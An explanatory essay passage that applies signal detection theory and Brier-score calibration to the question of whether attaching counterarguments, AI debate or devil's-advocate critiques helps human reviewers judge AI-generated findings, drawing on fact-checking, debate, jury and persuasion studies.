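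Fernbach and his colleagues think that people focus on the cause in front of them and forget the others. Someone who reads about a $250 credit considers whether $250 is enough, not fuel prices or better batteries. The equivalent in review would be a critic whose only objection to the double refund is that the function has a misleading name. The reviewer sees that this is weak and accepts the finding without asking whether the database locks the row, which they might have asked if they had read no counterargument. This rise in belief is irrational because the reviewer has learned nothing and has lost sight of a real doubt.

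Faint praise can produce a similar drop for a better reason. Harris and colleagues gave 95 students a fictional application to study mathematics at university and asked how strongly they thought the university should accept the applicant, James, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then showed the students a reference:

- When James's mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, ratings fell.
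- When a tutor who met James once a term wrote the same thing, ratings did not reliably change.
- When the teacher first praised James's mathematical ability and then mentioned his punctuality, the second remark raised ratings.

The students were reacting to what the teacher had left out. Write $h$ for "James is good at mathematics" and $n$ for a reference that doesn't mention his ability. Silence should lower belief in $h$ whenever

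$$P(n \mid h) < P(n \mid \text{not } h),$$

that is, whenever the writer would be more likely to stay silent about a bad mathematician than about a good one. That holds for a well-informed teacher who wants to help but won't lie. It doesn't hold for a tutor who has no idea how good James is. The students' own estimates of these probabilities predicted their ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.43. In a later article, *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013), the same three psychologists again attribute the effect to an inference from critical missing evidence.

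For a critic, $n$ is the absence of any serious objection. In the worked example, 80% of the true survivors and 50% of the false ones lack a strong counterargument, and this difference produces the 83%. The inference is sound if the critic, like the teacher, had access to the relevant code and was told to give its best objection. If the critic saw only the claim, it is like the tutor, and a weak objection from it is not evidence that the claim is true.

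Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested whether the effect depends on what people expect of the person making the argument. In their game, two contestants see five sticks that are hidden from a judge, each between one and nine inches long. One contestant wants the judge to conclude that the sticks average more than five inches, the other that they average less, and each may reveal one stick. If the first contestant shows a six-inch stick and would have shown the longest one available, the judge can infer that no other stick is longer, so the stick weakens that contestant's case even though it is above five inches.

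The 723 participants first said which stick a contestant would choose to show, then acted as judges. Two thirds expected the contestant to pick the most persuasive stick. Among them, a weak stick backfired, moving the average judgment to 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The average among the others was 50.1. Barnett and colleagues did not assign these expectations at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how attentive they were.

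The two explanations partly conflict. Fernbach's second experiment ruled out the possibility that people take weak evidence to mean stronger evidence doesn't exist, according to the abstract reproduced in a forum discussion called *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*. Several commenters replied that lowering one's estimate for that reason can be rational. Both explanations could be right for different material, since nobody in particular is arguing for electric cars in the tax-credit item, while the contestants in the stick game openly want to win. A critic is more like a contestant, but a third of the participants in that game didn't expect the strongest evidence, so a team should tell reviewers whether the critic was told to lead with its best objection.

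Weak objections can also make a good one less persuasive. In *The paradox of argument strength*, people who read one strong argument for renovating a public swimming pool supported the project more (4.32 on average) than people who also read four weak ones (4.04). *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making* links results like this to people averaging evidence instead of adding it up. A critic that lists four irrelevant style complaints alongside a sound objection, such as that a lock prevents the second payment, may therefore leave the reviewer too confident in the finding.

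### When an answered objection makes a finding more believable

Many counterarguments reach the reviewer with a reply, and research on persuasion has long compared messages that include the other side's objections with messages that leave them out. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) summarises Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis of this research. In 42 studies, messages that raised objections and refuted them were more persuasive than messages that ignored them, with an average correlation of 0.08. In 65 studies, messages that mentioned objections without refuting them were less persuasive than messages that ignored them, with a correlation of −0.05.

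Both effects are small. If half of all readers were persuaded, a correlation of 0.08 would mean that about 54% of those who saw the answered objection were persuaded, compared with 46% of those who didn't. The effects also vary from case to case. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) pooled all 107 comparisons and found an average of almost exactly zero. They estimated that a new study's result could fall anywhere between −0.28 and 0.27. So showing a counterargument with a reply will probably make a finding somewhat more persuasive than showing the counterargument alone, but it may not do so in a particular display.

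These studies measured persuasion, not accuracy, and someone arguing for a false claim can also raise an objection and rebut it. In most of the studies, the same person presumably wrote the claim, the objection and the answer, and could choose an objection that was easy to answer. A separate critic is less likely to choose an easy objection, so a reviewer has more reason to be impressed by a good reply.

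How much a good reply should raise the reviewer's confidence depends on how often false findings get one too. Suppose the first model writes a convincing reply for 80% of the true survivors and 60% of the false ones, which is plausible for a model that writes fluently about anything. A convincing reply then raises the probability from 75% only to 80%. Now suppose someone instead runs a test that clearly defeats the objection for 40% of the true survivors and 5% of the false ones. If a finding passes, its odds of being true rise from 3:1 to 24:1, a probability of 96%. The reviewer should then be more confident than before, even if the counterargument looked strong, because few false findings pass the test.

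An answered objection may also affect how the reviewer treats later ones. William McGuire's inoculation theory, from the early 1960s, holds that people who meet a weakened objection together with its refutation become better at resisting stronger attacks on the same belief. That helps someone who wants a belief to last, but a reviewer should remain open to the stronger attack. Suppose a reviewer has read why the row lock doesn't prevent a double refund, and a colleague then points out that the payment provider rejects duplicate refunds. The reply about the lock doesn't address this new objection, so the reviewer has to judge it from scratch.

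## Whether reviewers judge better or only accept less

Reviewers who accept fewer false findings once they see counterarguments may have become better at spotting false findings, or they may have become warier of every finding and now reject more true ones too. A team that counts only the false findings accepted will treat both changes as improvements.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. The first part, discrimination, is a reviewer's ability to tell true findings from false ones, regardless of how readily they accept findings overall (their acceptance threshold). Showing an objection beside a finding could change the reviewer's discrimination, their threshold, or both.

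### Measuring discrimination apart from caution

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. It assumes that each finding strikes the reviewer as more or less convincing, and that the reviewer accepts those above some threshold. True findings are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written $d'$ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. If a reviewer accepts a share $H$ of the true findings and a share $F$ of the false ones, then

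$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so $z(0.50) = 0$, $z(0.84) \approx 1$ and $z(0.16) \approx -1$. The second quantity, $c$, is the threshold, which is zero for a neutral reviewer, positive for one who leans towards rejecting and negative for one who leans towards accepting.

A reviewer who accepts 84% of true findings and 50% of false ones has a $d'$ of 1, and so does one who accepts 50% of true findings and 16% of false ones. The second reviewer accepts about a third as many false findings, but only by being stricter with all findings, and so rejects half of the true ones. A display that moved a reviewer from the first pair of rates to the second would look like a success to anyone who measured only over-reliance.

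A $d'$ of 0 means guessing. With a neutral threshold, a reviewer with a $d'$ of 1 is right about 69% of the time, and one with a $d'$ of 2 is right about 84% of the time.

### Both sides of a claim

People who propose showing both sides most often have in mind the experiment in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which had 80 crowdworkers judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool their readers, and people working without help were right only 59% of the time. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, was given ten retrieved Wikipedia passages about each claim and was right on 78% of the claims.

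Sixteen people saw only the claims. Another 16 also saw the retrieved passages, and another 16 saw ChatGPT's verdict with a paragraph explaining it. A fourth group saw ChatGPT argue in one paragraph that the claim was true and, in another beside it, that the claim was false. The last group saw the passages and the one-sided explanation.

The table splits people's accuracy by whether ChatGPT's verdict was right. The last two columns are rough calculations from the published averages, not results that Si and colleagues report.

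| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Verdict and one-sided explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages, verdict and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

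Since every claim is either true or false, $H$ is the accuracy where the AI was right, and $F$ is 100% minus the accuracy where it was wrong. For the one-sided explanation, $z(0.87) - z(0.65)$ is about $1.13 - 0.39$, or 0.74.

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided display raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT was wrong and lowered it from 87% to 73% when ChatGPT was right. People's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones barely changed (discrimination went from 0.74 to 0.76), but their threshold for agreeing rose by about half a standard deviation, so they agreed less often in both cases.

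With 16 people per group, each of these $d'$ values could easily be off by 0.2. So the passages may not have been better than the two arguments, and the two arguments may have brought a modest improvement that was too small to detect with groups this size.

The two-sided display also left out ChatGPT's verdict, so moving to it from the one-sided display both added an opposing argument and removed the AI's answer. The thresholds in the table suggest that removing the verdict caused much of the shift. In the two groups that saw the verdict, $c$ was −0.76 and −0.65. In the three that didn't, it lay between −0.35 and −0.15, even without an opposing argument. A reviewer of AI findings always knows the verdict, because the finding is the verdict. An attached counterargument may therefore cause a smaller shift than the one Si and colleagues measured.

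Participants explained that in 41.8% of cases they chose between two opposing paragraphs by which side seemed more convincing. This worked when the wrong side was visibly weak and failed when ChatGPT made something up. For example, one false claim said that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins. The paragraph against the claim correctly ranked him fifth, but some readers believed the paragraph in favour, which only repeated that he was third.

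In another 26.9% of cases, both paragraphs supported the same answer because ChatGPT had failed to argue its assigned side. Readers took this as a sign that there was no case for the other answer, and adopted the shared one. A critic that sometimes fails to object would give reviewers the same useful clue, but they lose it if the critic is strictly instructed always to object.

### When extra caution pays

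If a display mostly makes reviewers stricter, its value depends on how many of the findings are true. In the figures from Si and colleagues, the two-sided display gains 21 correct decisions for every 100 false verdicts and loses 14 for every 100 true ones. If a share $p$ of the findings is true, the change in accuracy is

$$0.21\,(1-p) - 0.14\,p,$$

which falls to zero at $p = 0.21/0.35 = 0.60$. Below a precision of 60% the display raises accuracy, and above it the display lowers accuracy.

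GitHub measured 75% precision for one tier of its review service. At that precision, reviewers like these would decide about 74 of 100 findings correctly with the one-sided display and about 69 with both sides. Accepting every finding unread would get 75 right. When reviewers are this poor at telling true findings from false ones and most findings are true, human review adds nothing to accuracy, and making reviewers warier lowers it.

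Accuracy counts both errors equally, and a team seldom does. Suppose that accepting a false finding costs $k$ times as much as rejecting a true one. The display then breaks even when $0.21\,k\,(1-p) = 0.14\,p$, or

$$p = \frac{3k}{2 + 3k}.$$

| Cost of accepting a false finding, relative to rejecting a true one | Precision above which the two-sided display does harm |
|---|---|
| Half as much ($k = 0.5$) | 43% |
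| The same ($k = 1$) | 60% |
| Three times as much ($k = 3$) | 82% |
| Ten times as much ($k = 10$) | 94% |

For GitHub's 75%, the display would be worthwhile only if $k$ were above 2. For the 90.6% precision Anthropic reported for its serious security findings, $k$ would have to be above 6.4. In security work $k$ may well be below 1, because a maintainer who wrongly accepts the double refund finding loses an afternoon on a needless patch, while one who wrongly rejects it leaves a bug that can lose money for months. Wrongly accepting a finding is the worse error when it leads an automated process to rewrite working code or a journal to accuse an author of an error.

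The 60% limit comes from crowdworkers, trivia questions and a model several generations old, so it shouldn't be treated as a general rule. The formula carries over better to other settings. If a display raises accuracy on false findings by $a$ and lowers it on true ones by $b$, the limit is $ka/(b + ka)$. A team can measure $a$ and $b$ on its own reviewers. If the display doesn't reduce accuracy on true findings, $b$ is zero and the display helps at any precision.

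### Ten displays at Google DeepMind

The Google DeepMind fact-checking study, the source of the earlier example of a useful confidence figure, found a display of that kind. Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the same task at once, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked without AI help. The others saw different parts of the AI checker's output: its search results, selected quotations from web pages, reasoning, verdict and confidence.

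They focused on the 280 low-confidence sentences, where the checker did worse than people working alone. The figure marked with an asterisk in the table is calculated from the others in its row.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
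| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45%* |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | not reliably different from no help | not reliably different from no help |

(A figure caption in the paper puts unaided accuracy at 69.3%, but the appendix has 67.3%, which also fits the split results.)

When people saw the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence, they followed the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong, as people had with the one-sided explanation in the older experiment. By the same rough calculation as before, $d'$ was about 0.95, compared with 0.85 for people without help, while $c$ fell from −0.14 to about −0.60, so nearly all of the change was in the threshold.

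Only the display that showed evidence without the verdict raised overall accuracy by a statistically reliable amount. It raised $d'$, which measures how well people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, from about 0.85 to 1.18 and barely changed the threshold. Jain and colleagues suggest that the pages the checker found could be accurate and useful even when its conclusion was wrong.

Of the ten displays, the debate is the most similar to an attached counterargument. It showed two complete outputs, each with its own search results, evidence and reasoning, one concluding that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. Showing one full output had made people over-rely on it. Adding an opposing one removed the over-reliance, but it also removed the benefit, since people who read the debate did no better than unaided people on the sentences that the checker got right. Their overall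 accuracy was reliably lower than that of people who saw only evidence.

Readers may have given up on the debate display, which had twice as much text as the next longest. Nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and neither side answered the other. As in the experiment with ChatGPT, readers weren't told which conclusion the AI favoured. Both experiments therefore tested readers who saw two opposing arguments presented as equals, while a reviewer of a surviving finding sees a claim that the system endorses and an objection that has already failed.

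Debate did better in a newer experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). It significantly improved the accuracy of human judges and corrected far more of their beliefs than it reversed. Consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer that may be wrong, did not improve accuracy. If debate had only made the judges more suspicious, there would be no reason to expect them to become more accurate. So arguments on both sides can improve judgement, and the poor result at DeepMind may have come more from using two long, unconnected texts than from presenting opposing arguments. Weaker AI models improved much less reliably when they acted as judges, which is a warning for teams that plan to have another model read the counterarguments in the reviewer's place.

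The result for evidence has more support. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents. Those who saw retrieved passages did about as well as those who had the whole document, and worked faster. Those who saw a model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer were also quick, but relied on the AI too much and were less accurate, especially when the answers were long.

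Evidence can help only if people look at it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or ask for more research, with the underlying documents one click away. Participants named the documents as their most useful source whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used them less when the display also had a written explanation, returning to them when the explanation seemed flawed. These ratings measure what people found useful, which may differ from what made them accurate. Still, the study suggests that attaching a counterargument, which gives reviewers two paragraphs of argument to read, may lead them to open the code less often.

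The double refund illustrates this difference. The critic's objection about the row lock is a paragraph of prose, while the evidence behind it is four or five lines of code, including the line that releases the lock. A reviewer can reach either conclusion from those lines alone, but has to decide whom to believe if shown only the prose.

### Giving people only the uncertain cases

Jain and colleagues also tested a way to use human judgement without having people review every sentence. They accepted the checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62%, sent the other 280 sentences to people, and took the majority vote.

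| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 87.7% |
| The AI, with unaided people on uncertain cases | 89.3% |
| The AI, with people who saw evidence on uncertain cases | 91.3% |

The gain comes from the 280 uncertain sentences, where the majority vote of people who saw evidence was right 84.5% of the time, 24 points higher than the checker. On the remaining sentences, the checker was right about 92% of the time, and people would mostly have added errors. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it did well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a new set.

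In adversarial review, the critic could do this sorting, and reviewers could spend their time on findings whose counterarguments remain unresolved. That would work only if those findings are the most likely to be false, just as low confidence indicated the checker's errors.

The researchers later repeated the comparison with the same pool of people, who had by then done many such tasks. Without help, they were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. Seeing evidence no longer improved their accuracy. People who saw the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, were right on 70.0%, which was worse than people with no help. The improvement in unaided accuracy may not all have come from practice, since the later groups could have contained better raters. Either way, the help was useful only when raters were less accurate on their own.

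That finding should worry anyone who tests a display on crowdworkers and then gives it to experienced maintainers. Motivation doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Jain and colleagues offered people double their hourly pay for being right at least 80% of the time, but those who saw the checker's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it.

### A devil's advocate and other dissent

The earlier experiments put the opposing case beside the AI's answer. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead directed it at the person's own choice. Its 140 participants sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. Each person chose a category, received help from an AI, and then made a final choice.

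The AI played one of three roles. As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted the words for and against it. As an analyser, it highlighted words for and against every category and recommended none. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the participant's choice and pointed to an alternative, even when the AI's prediction matched that choice. Half the participants had an AI that was right 90% of the time, and half had one that was right 65% of the time. People working alone were right about 80% of the time.

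With the weaker AI, the devil's advocate produced less over-reliance than the recommender. With the stronger AI, it produced more under-reliance, because it led people to doubt correct answers that the AI itself agreed with. Final accuracy shows that this was no bargain:

- With the 90% AI, the recommender gave significantly higher accuracy than either of the other roles.
- With the 65% AI, the analyser gave significantly higher accuracy than the devil's advocate, and the recommender was not reliably different from the analyser.

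Participants didn't want to go on working with the devil's advocate at either level of accuracy.

In adversarial review, the critic attacks a finding that the reviewer has no stake in, whereas Ma and colleagues' AI attacked a choice that the participant had just made. The highlighted words were also a much thinner objection than a written argument. But like a critic told to refute everything, the devil's advocate objected whether or not anything was wrong, so only the content of its objections could help anyone tell whether something was.

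*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) measured the threshold directly and also found that recommendations affect it. In the experiment, 290 people judged whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words that included misleading associations. The AI's output was right 70% of the time. People who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before saying yes than people who worked alone, with $c$ lower by 0.19. When the display added ways to explore alternative interpretations, $c$ was still lower by 0.21. Only people who could explore the evidence without seeing a recommendation kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Neither discrimination nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups.

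So showing alternatives beside a recommendation did not eliminate the recommendation's influence, at least when people had to explore the alternatives themselves. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their thresholds shifted just as much. If the same holds for code review, a senior engineer will see through more bad objections than a junior one, but will be equally swayed by a display that makes every finding look slightly more or less acceptable.

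Dissent among AI systems has similar effects. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions with advice from panels of three or five AIs. They more often adopted correct advice when the panel was unanimous, and more often kept a correct first answer when even one member disagreed. Accuracy didn't necessarily rise, because dissent made people less likely to follow the majority whether it was right or wrong.

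Readers can also fail to use a disagreement at all. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI's advice drew on different kinds of input, and some participants could see what each input separately suggested. Agreement between the inputs made people follow the advice more. Disagreement helped indicate when the AI was wrong, but seeing it did not change people's decisions. One possible reason is that the interface showed the disagreement without explaining what it meant. Reviewers are in much the same position when they see a counterargument but aren't told whether anyone answered it.

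Making reviewers stricter could make their decisions worse, because in many settings people already accept too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's first judgement, the person switched to its answer in only 34% of cases where the AI was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. By the same rough arithmetic, these rates give a $d'$ of about 0.43, with a threshold of 0.63 on the side of rejecting.

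Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which a second person who had not seen the AI's answer settled every disagreement. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disputes where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. The resulting $d'$ of about 0.48 is hardly any better. But the threshold moved to −0.31, and because the AI was right in about three of every five disputes, siding with it more often helped. Accuracy over all cases rose by 4.45 percentage points, though the procedure required a second person for between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

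The result here improved almost entirely because the threshold for acceptance was lower. A reviewer who has read a piece of code and seen nothing wrong is in the same position as those first judges when a finding arrives. If such reviewers are already too reluctant to accept findings, a counterargument that adds to their reluctance will make their decisions worse, even if showing them both sides seems fair.

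### Opposing experts in court

Jury researchers have used the same distinction for decades under other names. Expert testimony about eyewitnesses can leave jurors' judgments unchanged, make them distrust every eyewitness (scepticism, a change of threshold), or teach them which eyewitnesses to trust (sensitivity, a gain in discrimination). *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* summarizes 12 studies from before 1995. Testimony increased scepticism in 10 of them, but only two of the eight that could also measure sensitivity found any increase in it.

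In those studies an expert cast doubt on a witness, but an expert who casts doubt on another expert is a closer parallel to a critic. In 1993, in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the US Supreme Court named contrary evidence and cross-examination among the protections against bad science in court. The hope was that jurors would recognize that a study was flawed once somebody pointed out the flaw.

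Results from mock trials have mostly not supported that hope. In a 2008 experiment, mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence's expert relied on better or worse research, and in some versions the prosecution called its own expert. Jurors convicted more often when there was an opposing expert, whether or not the defence's research was sound. It made no difference whether the prosecution's expert addressed the research's actual methods. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, in which a psychologist looks back on thirty years of such work, the opposing testimony led jurors to doubt both experts.

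Reviewers have two possible advantages over these jurors. They can look at the code, while a juror can't rerun the study. They may also learn that the objection failed, but jurors hear two experts without being told which is right. However, a maintainer who works through forty findings in a day gives each one far less attention than a jury gives its only case.

Some objections did make jurors more discerning. The same review mentions an opposing expert who used a visual demonstration to show jurors the flaws in a study and how they undermined its conclusion, which made jurors more sensitive to quality. Cross-examination also helped jurors notice a missing control group, but not that a psychological test was unreliable. In *Individual versus group decision making*, mock jurors became more sensitive to the difference in quality between two experts when cross-examination exposed real flaws in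 the weaker expert's evidence, partly because it gave them something useful to deliberate about. Most reviewers work alone, so they would miss that part of the benefit.

In each of these exceptions, the objection directed jurors to the flaw itself. *Battling to a draw* (Mitchell and Garrett, 2021) compared three rebuttals among 1,716 participants in a mock trial where the prosecution's expert had matched a fingerprint to the defendant. One rebuttal was a general explanation that fingerprint comparison can go wrong, another was that this particular print was unsuitable for comparison, and the third was that it did not come from the defendant. All three changed how people saw the evidence, but the two that provided new facts about the print worked best.

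A critic can object to the double refund in general or specific terms. The general objection that language models often misunderstand database locks applies equally to correct and false findings, so it can only make the reviewer warier. A specific objection names the line that takes the lock, which the reviewer can check. Mitchell and Garrett measured how much each rebuttal changed people's views, not whether those views became more accurate, so their result doesn't prove that specific objections help reviewers tell correct findings from false ones. A specific objection that is false might be just as persuasive as one that is true.

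They also found that the effect of a rebuttal depended on whether the juror was more concerned about convicting the innocent or about acquitting the guilty. In the break-even formula, $k$ is the ratio of the harms from these two kinds of error. Reviewers will judge every counterargument by their own view of that ratio unless the team tells them which error it fears more.

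## Whether reviewers' confidence becomes more accurate

Discrimination and thresholds describe yes-or-no decisions, but reviewers who accept the same finding can differ widely in confidence. A reviewer who is 55% sure of the double refund will probably ask a colleague to look, while one who is 95% sure will start writing a patch. Counterarguments that made this confidence more accurate could be worth showing even if they changed few decisions.

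### Scoring confidence

The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability a reviewer gives that finding $i$ is true, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 90% scores 0.01 if the finding is true and 0.81 if it is false. A reviewer who always says 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the findings are true, so a reviewer who scores above 0.25 does worse than one who always says 50%.

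The score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a little algebra separates them. Group the findings by the probability the reviewer stated. Let $n_k$ be the number of findings given probability $p_k$, let $t_k$ be the share of those that are true, and let $t$ be the share of all findings that are true. Then

$$BS = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(p_k - t_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(t_k - t)^2}_{\text{discrimination}} \;+\; \underbrace{t(1-t)}_{\text{base rate}}.$$

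Calibration error is zero for a perfectly calibrated reviewer. The discrimination term, which statisticians usually call resolution, grows as the reviewer sorts findings into groups that differ more in how often they are true. The base-rate term depends only on the findings.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 findings, of which 75 are true. Without counterarguments, the reviewer is 95% sure of 60 findings, and 51 of them (85%) are true. The reviewer is 70% sure of the other 40, and 24 of them (60%) are true. The reviewer's confidence is ten percentage points too high in both groups. The team then adds counterarguments, and the reviewer sorts the findings into the same two groups but is 20 percentage points less sure of each one.

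| | Confidence in the 60 | Confidence in the 40 | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without counterarguments | 95% | 70% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.1825 |
| With counterarguments | 75% | 50% | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.1825 |
| Perfect calibration | 85% | 60% | 0 | 0.015 | 0.1725 |

The reviewer is now more cautious but no better calibrated, because their confidence is ten points too low instead of ten points too high. If they accept findings at 70% confidence or above, the 40 less certain findings now fall below the threshold, including 24 true ones. A team that checked only for overconfidence would find that the counterarguments had eliminated it, and would miss the new underconfidence.

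Even a perfect reader of the counterarguments may improve the Brier score by only about 0.02. The ideal reader in the earlier example, who put findings with strong counterarguments at 55% and the rest at 83%, would score about 0.172. Giving every finding the average of 75% would score 0.1875.

### Reasons against one's own answer

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), the psychologists Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and had them state how likely they were to be right. People were overconfident, but less so if they had first listed reasons for and against each answer. In another experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote down a reason. Their confidence became more accurate only if they wrote a reason against their answer. The psychologists thought that people look for support for the answer they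 have chosen and neglect whatever contradicts it.

A critic saves reviewers the work of thinking of counterarguments, but that work may be what made people's confidence more accurate when they wrote their own. People who try to think of an objection and can't have some evidence that their answer is right, and they lose that evidence when a critic always objects. People also understand the reasons they write themselves and usually believe them, whereas a critic may raise an objection that is false or that the reviewer can't judge.

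The objection may not even go against what the reviewer thinks. In the 1980 experiments, a reason against the person's own answer improved calibration, but a reason in favour of it did not. A critic argues against the AI's finding, which the reviewer may already doubt. If the reviewer has read the refund function, seen the lock and decided that the code is safe, the critic's paragraph gives them a reason in favour of their own view.

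### Debate and the lone consultant

Most of the recent evidence about confidence comes from experiments that compare debate with consultancy. Later experiments followed the design of *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), in which judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read in full, after hearing arguments from people who had the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing a lone consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

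*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy. When the researchers discarded the answers that judges were least sure of, debate also gave higher accuracy at every cutoff. The 21 judges differed less from one another in accuracy and calibration under debate, mainly because their results varied widely when a lone consultant argued for a wrong answer. A critic has less to add for a code reviewer, who can open the file, than for the judges in both experiments, who lacked the text that the debaters could quote.

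*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which the judges already had opinions. The study recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims, for example that cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical masks. The judges first gave an answer and a confidence rating. They then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o arguing opposite sides or one copy arguing for an assigned side, which was correct about half the time. After three rounds, they answered again. Each setup produced 448 sessions.

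Debate improved the Brier score from 0.272 to 0.231, and consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. These scores compare judges' confidence in their own answers with whether those answers were right, so the base-rate term is the judges' accuracy multiplied by their error rate. Subtracting that term leaves calibration error minus discrimination, the part of the score that depends on confidence. The last two columns below are rough calculations from the published figures.

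| | Accuracy | Brier score | Part due to accuracy | Part due to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debate | 63.2% | 0.272 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| After debate | 70.1% | 0.231 | 0.210 | 0.021 |
| Before consultancy | 61.4% | 0.266 | 0.237 | 0.029 |
| After consultancy | 60.0% | 0.335 | 0.240 | 0.095 |

More than half of debate's improvement came from judges being right more often. The rest, about 0.018, came from their confidence better matching whether they were right. Consultancy barely changed how often judges were right, so nearly all of its harm came from making their confidence less accurate.

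Judges remained overconfident even after a debate, especially when they rated their confidence above 80%. Their ratings scored 0.231, where lower is better, while rating every answer 70% would have scored 0.210. Some of this may be due to the scale, which ran from 0 to 100. Someone choosing between two answers should be at least 50% sure of the chosen one, but people who use the scale to show how sure they feel may give it a 30.

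The lone consultant did most harm by talking judges out of correct answers. When judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, about half changed their minds. Among judges with mainstream views, such reversals happened in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates. The version published later in 2025 adds human judgments of climate claims. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. The Brier scores above come from the COVID-19 claims alone.

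### Both arguments beside an AI that is usually right

An experiment closer to a reviewer's work gave a less encouraging result. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants stated a probability before and after talking freely with GPT-3.5. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and its direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Before the conversation, half the participants read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

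Reading both arguments made people shift less toward the model's answer. The average shift would have taken someone who started at 50% confidence in that answer to 74% if they had read the arguments, and to 83% if they hadn't. People who had read the arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, but there was no reliable evidence that the arguments improved it. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The Brier score was worse with the arguments (0.376 against 0.329), and the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

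Those two scores can't be compared with the ones from the COVID-19 experiment. If a group was right 73% of the time and everyone felt completely certain of every answer, the Brier score as defined above would be 0.27. It could reach 0.376 only if people were much surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones. It is more likely that the scores were calculated on a different scale. Some researchers, for instance, add the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the score. When Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) published *Confirmation Bias* in conference proceedings, they described this experiment as preliminary and left out the Brier scores. The direction of the difference is therefore more informative than its size.

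That direction is still surprising, because average trust of 74% nearly matches the model's 75% accuracy. But people's average trust can be right while their individual judgments are poor. If half of them give the model's answer a 95% chance of being correct and the other half give it 55%, regardless of whether it is correct, the average is 75% but the score is worse than if everyone had said 75%. Reading two opposed arguments may have had this kind of effect, making people hesitate over answers that deserved confidence as well as those that didn't.

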